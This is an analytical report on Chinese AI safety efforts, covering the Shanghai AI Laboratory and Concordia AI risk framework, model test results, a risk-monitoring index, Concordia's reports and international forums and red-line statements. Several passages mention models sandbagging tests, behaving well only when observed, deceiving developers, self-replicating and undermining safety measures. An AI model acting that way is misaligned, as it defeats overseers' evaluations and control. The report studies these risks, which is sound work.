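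Western writers also used the term "red line." *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) describes red lines at which developers must pause and reassess, and suggests that developers could set further ones for decisions about open release. It also notes that the main components of company frameworks already appear in ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894, its counterpart for AI.

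The six stages therefore have more than one possible source. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) combined AI companies' practices with established risk management five months before the Chinese framework appeared under almost the same title. Papadatos and Tse later both contributed to the survey by Ziosi and colleagues, so the two groups have had contact. But anyone starting from the ISO standards would probably arrive at similar stages, so it is hard to tell whether the Chinese team used the earlier framework.

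Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI define their red lines by outcomes in the world, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines its levels by what a model can do. According to Future AGI's *Frontier Model Safety Analysis 2026* (2026), a software vendor's summary, OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before deployment at "High" capability, and during development as well at "Critical" capability. These levels work much like yellow and red lines. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a scorecard from an American nonprofit that campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, found outcome-based thresholds at only one Western company, Meta.

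The frameworks also cover different risks. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, according to Future AGI, and has further categories for research. The Chinese framework includes accidents and systemic risks, and has red lines for persuasion and manipulation. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation, but in China the state already treats influence over public opinion as a security matter, which may make a red line on persuasion easier to accept.

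The biggest change is that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote the framework as a model for other developers, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI wrote rules for themselves. That fits Labenz's theory that Chinese companies see setting standards as the government's job. Because it is a model, the framework binds a company only if the company adopts it or a regulator requires it.

### Whether developers have adopted it

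Z.AI has come closest to adopting the framework. Three of its employees contributed to the November 2026 document, which uses the company's GLM-5.3 model as an example of staged release. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access through its online service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is what the yellow zone calls for. But the release began before the document appeared, and the document does not commit Z.AI to using the zones for its next model.

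There is less sign of adoption elsewhere. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a later edition of its survey, lists twelve developers with frontier safety policies, including companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none from China. A comparison table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) names a framework for each of five American companies and none for DeepSeek, Z.AI or Alibaba. Both sources cover published policies, so they would miss a company that used the Chinese framework privately. The institute's 2026 survey might have revealed private use, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond, nor did the American company xAI or the French company Mistral.

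According to Zhou Bowen's page on a Tsinghua University website, "international AI safety institutions" have adopted the work in the first test report, which the page credits to Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025). The page does not name the institutions or say whether they use the framework, borrow some of its tests or merely cite the report.

### The laboratory's tests

The first report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), came out in the same month as the framework. The laboratory tested models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, persuasion, scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and fraud by groups of AI agents. Scheming here includes being dishonest under pressure and deliberately doing badly on a test.

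No model crossed a red line in any area, or a yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Results were worst for persuasion, where most models were in the yellow zone. The researchers acknowledged that limits in their methods might have affected the accuracy of these assessments.

In all seven areas, a model that can hide its abilities during a test may score too low, which makes a green-zone rating less reliable. The problem has grown since 2025 because frontier models have become better at telling a test from real use, as Tse and colleagues note. Testers can partly address this by retraining a model to show its full abilities, as the open-weight framework recommends.

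The February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, dropped biology and chemistry as well as group fraud, and tested the other five areas in more detail. It acknowledges Concordia AI's part in the 2025 work but describes the update as a collaboration among the laboratory's own departments. Shanghai AI Lab's web summary, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, lists 13 models of up to a trillion parameters from American and Chinese developers.

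For cyberattacks, the laboratory built a benchmark called PACEbench with four kinds of task. A model had to exploit a single known flaw, find vulnerable machines among harmless ones, link several attacks together, or attack a system behind active defenses. The summary gives results for ten models:

| Model | Country | Single flaw | Mixed machines | Linked attacks | Defended system | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
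| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | China | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.190 |
| Doubao-seed-1.8 | China | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | China | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
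| Seed-OSS-36B | China | 0.290 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.075 |
| Kimi-K2 | China | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.063 |
| Grok 4 | US | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |

The two most capable models were American, but three of the six Chinese models beat Gemini and all six beat Grok. Most models could exploit some simple flaws, but none completed a full multi-stage attack.

The overall figures closely fit a weighted average that gives the single-flaw and defended tasks 20 percent each and the other two 30 percent each. For Claude, that is 0.2 × 0.590 + 0.3 × 0.370 + 0.3 × 0.133 + 0.2 × 0.333, or about 0.335. By the same calculation, MiniMax-M2.1 gets nearly half of its overall score from the defended tasks. A model would score 0.333 by solving one task out of three, so a single lucky success could have raised MiniMax-M2.1's rank considerably.

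The summary is also inconsistent. According to its text, every model failed to get past realistic defenses, but its table shows some success for three models. CAICT's later tests of attacks on real systems suggest that the figures are out of date in any case.

In conversations meant to change people's opinions, the models succeeded between 82 and 99 percent of the time. Shanghai AI Lab counted any shift in the intended direction as a success, however small, so a model that moved everyone slightly would score higher than one that completely changed half the listeners' minds. Larger models were not consistently more persuasive than smaller ones.

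The laboratory also tested remedies. For cyberattacks, it had one AI agent look for weaknesses while another repaired them, and after several rounds the defenses stopped about 90 percent of attacks. For persuasion, it used 9,566 records of human behavior to train models to resist attempts to change their positions. This could help protect AI agents from manipulation, but it does much less to protect people from persuasive models.

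### How Concordia AI's monitor works

A company usually tests its own models when it releases them, and uses whichever tests it likes. Concordia AI built its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to run the same tests on many companies' models and repeat them over time. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* names many of the benchmarks behind it:

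| Risk | Capability tests | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | WMDP-Cyber (knowledge), CyberSecEval2 (exploiting flaws), CyBench (hacking puzzles) | StrongReject (31 ways of tricking a model into answering) |
| Biology | BioLP-Bench (fixing laboratory procedures), LAB-Bench (cloning and DNA sequences) | SciKnowEval and SOSBench-Bio (refusing harmful requests), StrongReject |
| Chemistry | WMDP-Chem (knowledge) | SOSBench-Chem (refusing harmful requests), StrongReject |
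| Loss of control | None named | MASK (honesty) |

Each model gets a Capability Score and a Safety Score for a type of risk, and a Risk Index reflects both. Greater capability raises the risk and better safeguards lower it. Concordia AI's announcement gives neither the formula nor the weights, but a simplified index shows how the numbers can behave. Suppose that risk equals capability multiplied by the share of safety that is missing:

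| Invented model | Capability | Safety | Simplified risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | 80 × 0.10 = 8 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 60 × 0.50 = 30 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 50 × 0.30 = 15 |

Model A is the most capable model but the least risky because its safeguards are strong. If its safety score fell from 90 to 60, its risk score would rise from 8 to 32, even with no change in capability. Raising its capability score from 80 to 88 instead would add less than one point to its risk score. Large changes in an index like this may therefore come mainly from changes in safeguards.

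Concordia AI also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. In the invented example, A and B are on this frontier, but C is not, because B is more capable and less safe than C. Most of the real models on the frontier in 2025 were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. They were much more capable than other models but about as safe.

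### What the monitor has found

In the year before the first report, the highest Risk Index that any model had reached rose by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. This record can never fall, and one company can raise it by releasing a dangerous model even when every other company improves.

Capability rose quickly in some areas. The best score for exploiting software flaws went from 55.4 to 91.7, and the best score on hacking puzzles from 25 to 40. Four models did better than human experts at finding faults in biological laboratory procedures. Safeguards varied much more. Only 40 percent of models scored above 80 at resisting attempts to trick them, and only four models scored above 80 for honesty.

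The results depended heavily on the test. On SciKnowEval, 40 percent of models refused more than four-fifths of the harmful biology questions, compared with only 15 percent on SOSBench-Bio. Either result alone would give a misleading impression of how well companies had protected their models.

Differences between companies mattered as much as differences between countries. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in all four areas. For the Chinese DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families, risk in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry rose early and then fell. Tencent's Hunyuan models became much riskier in biology, while the sharp increase in loss-of-control risk came from Grok, an American family. A Claude model had the highest hacking score in Shanghai AI Laboratory's later tests, but Claude's risk in the index was low because its safeguards offset that ability.

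Users can retrain open-weight models to remove their safeguards. An index that gave such a model full credit for refusing harmful requests would therefore understate the danger it poses after retraining. The first report found open and closed models generally similar in capability and safety. Concordia AI's open-weight framework implies that an open model is riskier than a closed one with the same scores.

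In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter of the year, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that companies know how to train a model to refuse questions about weapons and can easily check whether it does. Honesty is harder to train and test, because a model may behave well only when it seems to be under observation. Customers and regulators also complain more about dangerous answers than about hidden tendencies. If the trend is real, it matters for China because official testing there focuses on whether a model's answers obey the rules.

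The loss-of-control result also depends more on proxies than the other results do. Concordia AI reasonably treats honesty as an early-warning sign, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. But a model that lies in a test may be unable to escape human control, and an honest model could still do serious damage if people gave it too much power.

In August 2026 Concordia AI announced results from version 2.0 of the platform under the heading "risk indices rise severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold". This is a far bigger increase than the 17 to 50 percent in the first report. It could still be consistent with better misuse safeguards in the spring, if capabilities grew faster than the safeguards or if newer models were less well protected. A severalfold increase in an index does not mean that a catastrophe has become several times more likely, because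 the scale has no unit of harm and a new version of the platform can bring new tests or weights. Measuring how much the models themselves had changed would require scoring old and new models in the same way.

### Whether the evaluator is independent

Concordia AI describes itself as an independent social enterprise in the document it wrote with Z.AI. It also advises AI companies, has taken consulting fees from clients it does not name, and wrote the open-weight framework with a company whose models an evaluator of frontier AI would normally test. A bad test result could embarrass a partner or put off a customer. Concordia AI also has an interest in finding that risks are rising, because such evidence makes its advice more valuable.

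These conflicts would be more likely to affect Concordia AI's judgments than the raw scores. Many of the monitor's benchmarks come from other researchers, so an outsider could rerun them and expose a false result. But Concordia AI decides which benchmarks to use, how much weight to give them and which findings to put in a headline. It has published monitor results in Chinese that are unflattering to Chinese companies, which is somewhat reassuring.

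Working with developers also has benefits, because an evaluator that knows their engineers can find out how a safeguard works and may persuade them to fix it. Few evaluators are entirely independent of developers. In December 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that external reviews across the industry were "far from independent". Readers could judge Concordia AI's results better if it stated next to each model's score whether the model's developer pays it.

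## The State of AI Safety in China reports

Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* series (the State reports) covers the country's AI safety rules, diplomacy, research and company practice, as well as expert and public opinion, while its risk monitor scores individual models. Four editions have come out, in October 2023, May 2024, 2025 and July 2026. Journalists quote the reports' figures, and Tse has used them to argue that America should take China's concern about AI risks seriously.

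### Written for foreigners

*New report on the state of AI safety in China*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reprints the summary of the first edition. The writers complained that people abroad understood little about China's views and actions on AI safety, and set out to "close that knowledge gap".

Concordia AI published that edition just over a week before the Bletchley Park summit, where Tse shared it with other attendees. Concordia's staff later briefed more than a dozen organizations. The spring 2024 edition of *State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) names five of them, all British or American: two Washington think tanks, Google DeepMind, the Frontier Model Forum and the Tony Blair Institute. Ng and Tse also discussed their findings on a Carnegie Council podcast, whose host asked what would most surprise his "largely Western listeners".

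None of the four editions seems to have come out in Chinese. A Chinese website that collects industry reports lists the May 2024 edition under a Chinese title, 中国人工智能安全全景报告 (roughly, "a panorama of AI safety in China"), but the text beneath it is in English. Many Chinese researchers could read it anyway, and a professor in Beijing might use it to find colleagues in Shanghai, but the State reports mostly carry information out of China. Concordia AI's Chinese-language reports or committee work would be more likely to lead a Chinese official to change a standard.

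### What the reports cover and leave out

The spring 2024 edition is a set of 107 slides. Its main chapters cover technical research, international governance, domestic governance, company practice, expert views and public opinion. The 2023 edition covered the same subjects in about 160 pages.

Zhou and colleagues count two kinds of system as frontier AI: highly capable general-purpose models, and narrower models with dangerous uses, such as some bioengineering models. In 2024 they included GPT-3.5 but not the older GPT-3. They also left out AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, because they considered it a low-risk narrow system.

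The reports exclude autonomous weapons and most of what English speakers call AI security, such as protecting model weights from theft and guarding data centers. They do cover a few subjects that belong to both safety and security, including AI-assisted cyberattacks and attempts to trick a model into misbehaving. When a Chinese document uses *anquan* and the context does not make the meaning clear, the reports translate it as "safety/security", which is clumsy English but preserves the ambiguity.

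The reports leave out the military, which keeps them manageable and probably makes them easier to write in Beijing. But they offer little help to American officials who worry mainly about the Chinese army's use of AI.

### How the conclusions changed

The 2023 edition found that Chinese companies had "largely adopted a passive approach" to controlling frontier risks. Those that described their testing had mostly checked models for truthfulness and toxic language. Chinese experts, however, often debated frontier risks in 2023, a subject that had rarely come up at the country's main AI conferences before then.

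By spring 2024, Chinese safety research had improved more than any other area. The first edition had found that Chinese safety tests did not focus on dangerous capabilities. Zhou and colleagues now cited SALAD-Bench, a set of tests from Shanghai AI Laboratory with more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. Researchers at Tianjin University were testing models for signs of power-seeking. Several well-known figures, including the investor Kai-Fu Lee, had also begun calling for AI companies to devote a minimum share of their staff or money to safety, usually 10 to 20 percent.

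Zhou and colleagues saw less change in government. National leaders wanted faster development and stronger *anquan*, but did not appear to focus on frontier safety. China's main science foundation budgeted 3 million yuan (about $400,000) for its first call for projects on aligning models with human values, and only two of the six topics concerned safety.

The chapter on public opinion is the weakest, as Zhou and colleagues admit. They found only one new poll in six months. In it, 63 percent of respondents agreed that continued AI development might lead to loss of control, but the pollsters did not explain "loss of control," and more than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35.

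By 2025, Tse wrote much more warmly about the government, saying that AI safety had become "a political priority" in China. Concordia AI released the 2026 edition on July 14 with an interactive website. The edition's best-known finding is a large increase in published research.

### How Concordia AI counts papers

For the 2024 edition, Concordia AI collected papers and preprints released between April 2023 and May 2024 with a "substantial contribution" from Chinese authors. The papers also had to be about frontier models, which in practice meant large models or AI for scientific research. A public database lists the papers and includes a guide to the method, so outsiders can dispute particular entries.

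Staff then sorted the papers into research directions, adapting categories from Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher:

| Direction | What it covers | An example from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Controlling what AI systems tend to do | A Fudan method for making AI agents follow social norms |
| Robustness | Withstanding attacks and unusual inputs | Attacks on GPT-4V and Google's Bard using altered images, from Tsinghua and the company RealAI |
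| Systemic safety | Wider dangers, such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes | Watermarks for AI-written text, from Fudan and ByteDance |
| Evaluations | Finding dangerous abilities | Tianjin University's tests for power-seeking |
| Interpretability | Explaining what happens inside a model | A Peking University study that read a model's "beliefs" from its internal activity |

Alignment had the most papers. Interpretability had few, partly because the rule about frontier models excludes studies of smaller models, which much interpretability research uses.

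"Frontier safety" is therefore a broad category, in which a paper on watermarks counts the same as a paper on nerve agents. The 2024 edition also describes a Shanghai AI Laboratory benchmark that tests models for Chinese values such as harmony as well as for harmlessness. Some alignment research also has commercial value, because customers want a model that does what they ask. A rising total shows growing interest in shaping how models behave, but not how many researchers are working on the risk of losing control of them.

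The reports also use "Chinese" loosely. One of the key groups in 2024 was at Microsoft Research Asia, part of an American company, and another was a ByteDance team whose safety researchers worked in the United States. Including them makes sense for following the research community, but someone estimating how much expertise Beijing could call on in an emergency might leave them out.

### The growth in papers

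Concordia AI's published figures rise at every step:

| Period | Papers a month | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months from April 2023 | 6 | Average |
| Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 | Average |
| June 2025 | About 36 | Single month |
| April 2026 | 57 | Single month |

The two averages imply that the whole 2024 dataset contained about 130 papers. At the April 2026 rate, Chinese researchers would produce that many in less than two and a half months.

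The later figures come from the 2026 edition, and EconoTimes reports them without giving the rule for including papers. Even if the rule stayed the same, the four figures would not form a precise series, because researchers often post papers around conference deadlines, so a single month can be unusually busy or quiet. But the rise from 15 to 57 is probably too large for an unusual month to explain fully.

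Some of the growth in Concordia AI's count of safety papers probably reflects a change of subject, because many Chinese AI researchers switched to large language models after ChatGPT appeared. For example, a laboratory that studied attacks on small image-recognition systems in 2022 and attacks on large language models in 2024 would begin to add to the count, though it might have the same number of people working on safety as before. Research on large models also grew quickly in general. To show that safety was getting a larger share of the effort, Concordia AI would have to compare its count with all Chinese papers on frontier models.

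### Twenty-eight key groups, mostly at universities

Concordia AI identified the main research groups by looking at the last two or three names on each paper, which it calls "anchor authors". In AI research, these are usually the senior people who guided the work. A group made the 2024 list if at least one of its members was an anchor author on three or more papers in the dataset. This rule would include a laboratory where one professor supervised three papers but leave out a company team where five people supervised two each.

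The 2023 edition listed 13 groups under a looser standard. For 2024, Concordia AI removed five that had published too little relevant work, merged two at Tsinghua and added four, leaving 11. The list got shorter even though the number of papers more than doubled, so the change in the standard affected its length more than the change in the field did.

The 2026 edition lists 28 groups, but that increase is also hard to interpret. If Concordia AI still requires three papers a year, more groups will qualify because each one publishes more. If it has raised the threshold again, the count understates the growth.

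Of the 28 groups, 20 are at universities, which is good evidence that academics lead the published work. It is weaker evidence about who does most of the safety work in China, because academics need publications for their careers and companies can keep their methods private. If an engineer at Alibaba spends all year making a model harder to misuse but writes no papers, that work doesn't affect the count.

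Zhou and colleagues also tried to judge the quality of the groups' safety research. Eight of the 11 groups in 2024 had an anchor author who had been a candidate for a best-paper award at a major conference or was among the most cited 2 percent of scientists in a field. They took this as a sign that the research would probably be good, but conceded that such measures are incomplete and out of date. The honors show that able scientists had entered the field, but most of them could have earned those honors for work unrelated to safety.

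### The newsletter and ChinAI

Concordia AI covers events between editions of the State report in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The newsletter had more than 700 subscribers by May 2024, including people in AI companies, governments, think tanks and the press. The staff planned to publish every two weeks, but *AI Safety in China #4* was late because they were finishing the first State report. They have averaged less than one issue a month since 2023, although they were close to the original schedule again in the fall of 2026.

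Items usually have a "Background" passage on what happened and an "Implications" passage on what Concordia AI thinks it means, so readers can accept the facts without accepting the interpretation. For instance, *AI Safety in China #1* quotes remarks from Baidu about gaining influence and an "entrance ticket to the global competition", then suggests that the company might be open to safety cooperation with foreign developers. A less hopeful reader could read the same remarks as being about competition.

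Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, gives readers more of the original text. Ding describes it as "(sometimes) weekly translations" of Chinese writing on AI. Readers vote on some of what he translates, and when they picked CAICT's safety tests, he translated part of a report on the previous year's results. He often starts with the main points, translates only selected passages and adds context, but readers can still see how a Chinese institution makes its own argument, including parts that a summary might drop.

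For a foreign official who wants to know exactly what CAICT wrote about loss of control, Ding's ChinAI is the place to start. It would be less useful for finding out whether CAICT's view is typical, because Ding picks one interesting document at a time. Concordia AI tries to cover the whole field, and its staff in Beijing can ask people what a document means. It also publishes English translations of Chinese experts' articles at chineseperspectives.ai.

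Ding recommended the 2023 State report to his readers and reached a similar conclusion about the trend. He told Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai, that China had made substantial progress on the risks of powerful AI and some of the momentum came from researchers as well as policy. His agreement is useful because he reads the Chinese sources himself and does not work for Concordia AI.

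### Whether the reports overstate Chinese concern

Concordia AI promotes international cooperation, and foreigners have less reason to cooperate with a country they think doesn't care about the risks. So Concordia AI has a motive to make Chinese officials and scientists look worried, even if every fact it reports is correct.

The motive is clearest in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse's 2025 opinion article for *Time*. Tse disputes the argument that America must race ahead because China ignores safety. He points out that Xi led a Politburo study session on AI and warned of "unprecedented" risks, and that China's national emergency plan listed AI safety alongside pandemics. Regulators required safety assessments before companies released generative AI, and had recently removed more than 3,500 products that broke the rules. China had also issued more national AI standards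 in six months than in the previous three years, and the number of frontier safety papers had more than doubled in a year.

This evidence refutes the claim that China has no interest in AI safety, but some of it depends on the broad meaning of *anquan*. Tse's colleague Ng had told an audience the year before that Chinese regulation concentrated on social stability and data security. The removal of 3,500 products shows that regulators enforce their rules, but most of those rules have little to do with bioweapons or runaway models. The number of standards has the same weakness. The paper count is much more relevant to frontier safety, but it measures what scientists study, and leaders may have other priorities. Colville warned in his China Media Project article that the Party's aims for AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists.

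Concern about AI risks also doesn't imply a willingness to slow down. When American AI leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), an article for the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project. But Xi said during his visit to Washington that month that AI must stay under human control, and the White House announced that the two governments had agreed to talks on its risks.

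The State reports are much more careful than the *Time* article. Zhou and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek's V2 paper lacked concrete safety measures. They found that Zhipu AI's definition of safety centered on harmful and controversial content, and that the company had published no research on the "superalignment" its chief scientist claimed to be pursuing. They reported an Ant Group executive's claim that nearly 20 percent of the payments company's large-model technical staff worked on ethics, but said they could not verify it. They also described the Chinese experts who had agreed on red lines for AI as a "small but influential" group.

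The newsletter also carries bad news that an organization trying to exaggerate Chinese concern about AI safety could easily have left out. In late 2025, Concordia AI reported CAICT's finding that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. When Xi said that China and the United States had good prospects for cooperating on AI, Concordia AI pointed out that the American side had not acknowledged discussing the subject.

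The reports are more optimistic in their general conclusions. The summary of the 2024 edition describes "a growing convergence of views on AI safety among major powers", partly because China and the United States had agreed to hold official talks on AI. The first meeting took place on May 14, 2024, the day Concordia AI published the report. In the *Time* article more than a year later, Tse complained that there had been no second meeting.

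Evidence from outside the reports reflects worse on companies than the reports' paper count does. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model, and nine had one by the day of launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, and the total includes models from years when few developers anywhere published such results.

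These findings are consistent with Concordia AI's figures, because university scientists write most of the papers and companies release most of the models. It would be a serious mistake to read 57 papers a month as a sign that Chinese companies test their products carefully, but the State reports cover research and company practice in separate chapters, and in 2024 the chapter on companies was the gloomier of the two.

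## Meetings, forums and visits as a channel

Concordia AI's reports rely heavily on what Chinese institutions publish, but in a meeting an engineer or an official can say things they would not put in writing. Meetings also let Chinese experts raise foreign ideas that an official might discount if they came only from a foreigner. At a forum that Concordia AI hosted in Shanghai on July 5, 2024, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian professor, presented the findings of an international review of AI risks. In the same session Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen, described the dangers of AGI and proposed ways to limit them.

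People from several countries can also write a statement together. If Tsinghua professors have signed a statement on AI red lines, a Chinese committee can borrow its wording without seeming to copy a foreign rule.

Officials need a safe reason to attend, and WAIC's official backing gives them one. Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government, opened the 2024 forum. He cited the Bletchley Declaration, China's own governance initiative and Shanghai's AI industry policy. He said the city would explore ways to test large models and would support safety researchers. In that setting, he could endorse safety work as part of Shanghai's plans without appearing to join a foreign campaign.

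### Concordia AI's forums at WAIC

Concordia AI had chaired a similar session in December 2023, at a conference organized by Tsinghua and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The 2024 forum was its first at WAIC to draw this mix of Turing Award winners, laboratory directors and officials. It covered safety research, testing, guidance and international cooperation.

The speakers agreed most about the technology. Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, and researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University all thought current alignment methods could not ensure that models were safe. The speakers differed on how much to spend on safety. Zhang Ya-Qin proposed 10 percent of AI research and development funding, while Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported a third.

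Zhang Linghan, the law professor who advises Chinese officials, pointed out limits to the Western approach of governing AI according to risk and said China was pursuing a strategy based on values. Wei Kai of CAICT presented a set of tests that checks for red lines but also emphasizes social ethics. Two people at the forum could therefore have agreed that AI needs red lines while having different lines in mind. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum asked for a "shared vocabulary" so that a term like "red-teaming", or attacking a model to find its weaknesses, would mean the same thing everywhere.

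In 2025, one of WAIC's main sessions was about safety for the first time. Concordia AI counted 16 side forums on AI safety and governance, out of more than 100, compared with 15 the year before. Concordia hosted one of the 16 and released several publications at the conference, including the risk framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory and a report on AI safety in Singapore.

At that year's main forum, Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, also warned that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human control. Concordia AI noted that he had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before. But his briefing came before the forum, and nothing connects his views to Concordia AI's events, so his warning is better evidence that WAIC makes such statements acceptable than that a bridging organization persuaded him.

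Concordia AI also held a workshop in Shanghai that July with the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua institutes. Participants discussed how countries could detect a crisis involving advanced AI and coordinate their response. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This helps participants speak frankly, but it also prevents outsiders from tracing an idea to a particular ministry or company. Concordia AI says the participants came from industry, universities, think tanks and international organizations, and doesn't mention governments.

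A year later, emergencies were a public topic at a forum on frontier AI and agents, held on July 19, 2026. CCTV News, the state broadcaster's news service, reported that the forum's three themes were monitoring risks, handling emergencies when agents get out of control, and managing frontier risks from a global perspective. The title and date match those of Concordia AI's forum. More than 20 experts and policymakers attended, including people from UN bodies, Chinese and foreign AI companies and Chinese research institutes.

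Concordia AI listed Bengio, Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan among the main speakers, together with Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy. They discussed open weights, recursive self-improvement and global governance.

The forum produced five outputs, including technical tools, rules for grading risks, emergency plans and a survey of the industry. CCTV's report described them as a complete system for managing AI safety, which is an overstatement because no company has to follow them. The report brought the ideas to a national audience with the state broadcaster's approval, but it didn't name Concordia AI or any speaker, so a Chinese official who saw it would not have learned who organized the event.

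*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives a less encouraging account of the same conference. Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts close to Chinese regulators understood "safety" mainly as security and control of information. He concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to make much progress, while joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse had a better chance. Brian Tse's impression partly supports this. He told Sixth Tone he was seeing more discussion in China of cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure.

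Graylin's forecast may have been too pessimistic about loss of control, since by September Concordia AI's newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk. It would be hard to credit the forum with that, because CnAISDA had held its own closed-door discussion of frontier safety and critical infrastructure the evening before the forum, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Anyone who attended both could have taken the same idea from either.

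### How scientists wrote the Shanghai Consensus

Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety try to end each meeting with a signed statement. Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the series in Oxford in October 2023, and the Safe AI Forum runs it. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In London, the participants drafted and signed their statement within three days, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Participants agree faster when many of them have signed earlier statements and can reuse the wording.

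The March 2024 meeting in Beijing produced the best-known list of red lines. Its statement said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its ability to do any of these things.

The Shanghai meeting ran from July 22 to 25, 2025, just before WAIC. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* names the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao works, as the local partner. The meeting's statement, the Shanghai Consensus, warned that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures, whereas previous statements had mostly treated the dangers as future ones.

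The signers asked frontier developers to give assurance that their systems are safe, and called for more research on AI that is safe by design. They also wanted countries to commit to red lines for AI behavior that others could verify. A promise that a model will never deceive anyone is hard to check, but outside testers could check whether a model copies itself to another computer when a test gives it the chance.

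Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Xue, Tse and Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, signed the text. Signers with closer ties to the companies and laboratories that build models included Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun; research scientists at Shanghai AI Laboratory; and Dan Hendrycks, who advised Elon Musk's company xAI. Their signatures did not commit their employers, but they make it harder to dismiss the statement as the work of professors with no experience releasing products.

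It is unclear whether anyone briefed officials on the statement. Before WAIC opened, Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also attended the meeting. During the conference, Hinton met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and told him that AI must remain under human control.

The official summaries of these meetings mention safety only in general terms. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, because his public speeches focused on such risks. Two signers had access to one of China's most senior officials around the time they signed, but there is no public account of them giving him the text or discussing its red lines. Fu or Xue could also have passed the text on privately.

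### Summits and international reports

The Beijing red lines reached ministers two months later, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Concordia AI was one of ten academic and civil society organizations invited, and Tse spoke in the ministers' session. He cited the Beijing dialogue's agreement on five red lines, mentioning deception and self-replication in particular, and proposed three steps. Countries would first define risks that none of them could tolerate. Organizations in every place that builds frontier models would then test continuously for early warnings. If a model crossed a threshold, governments would follow a response plan they had agreed on in advance, which might require more safety research and closer human oversight until someone had shown the model to be safe.

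Concordia AI later worked on all three. Its framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory includes red lines and early warnings, and the 2025 workshop and 2026 forum covered emergency response. This sequence is good evidence that Tse had a consistent plan and used each meeting to advance it.

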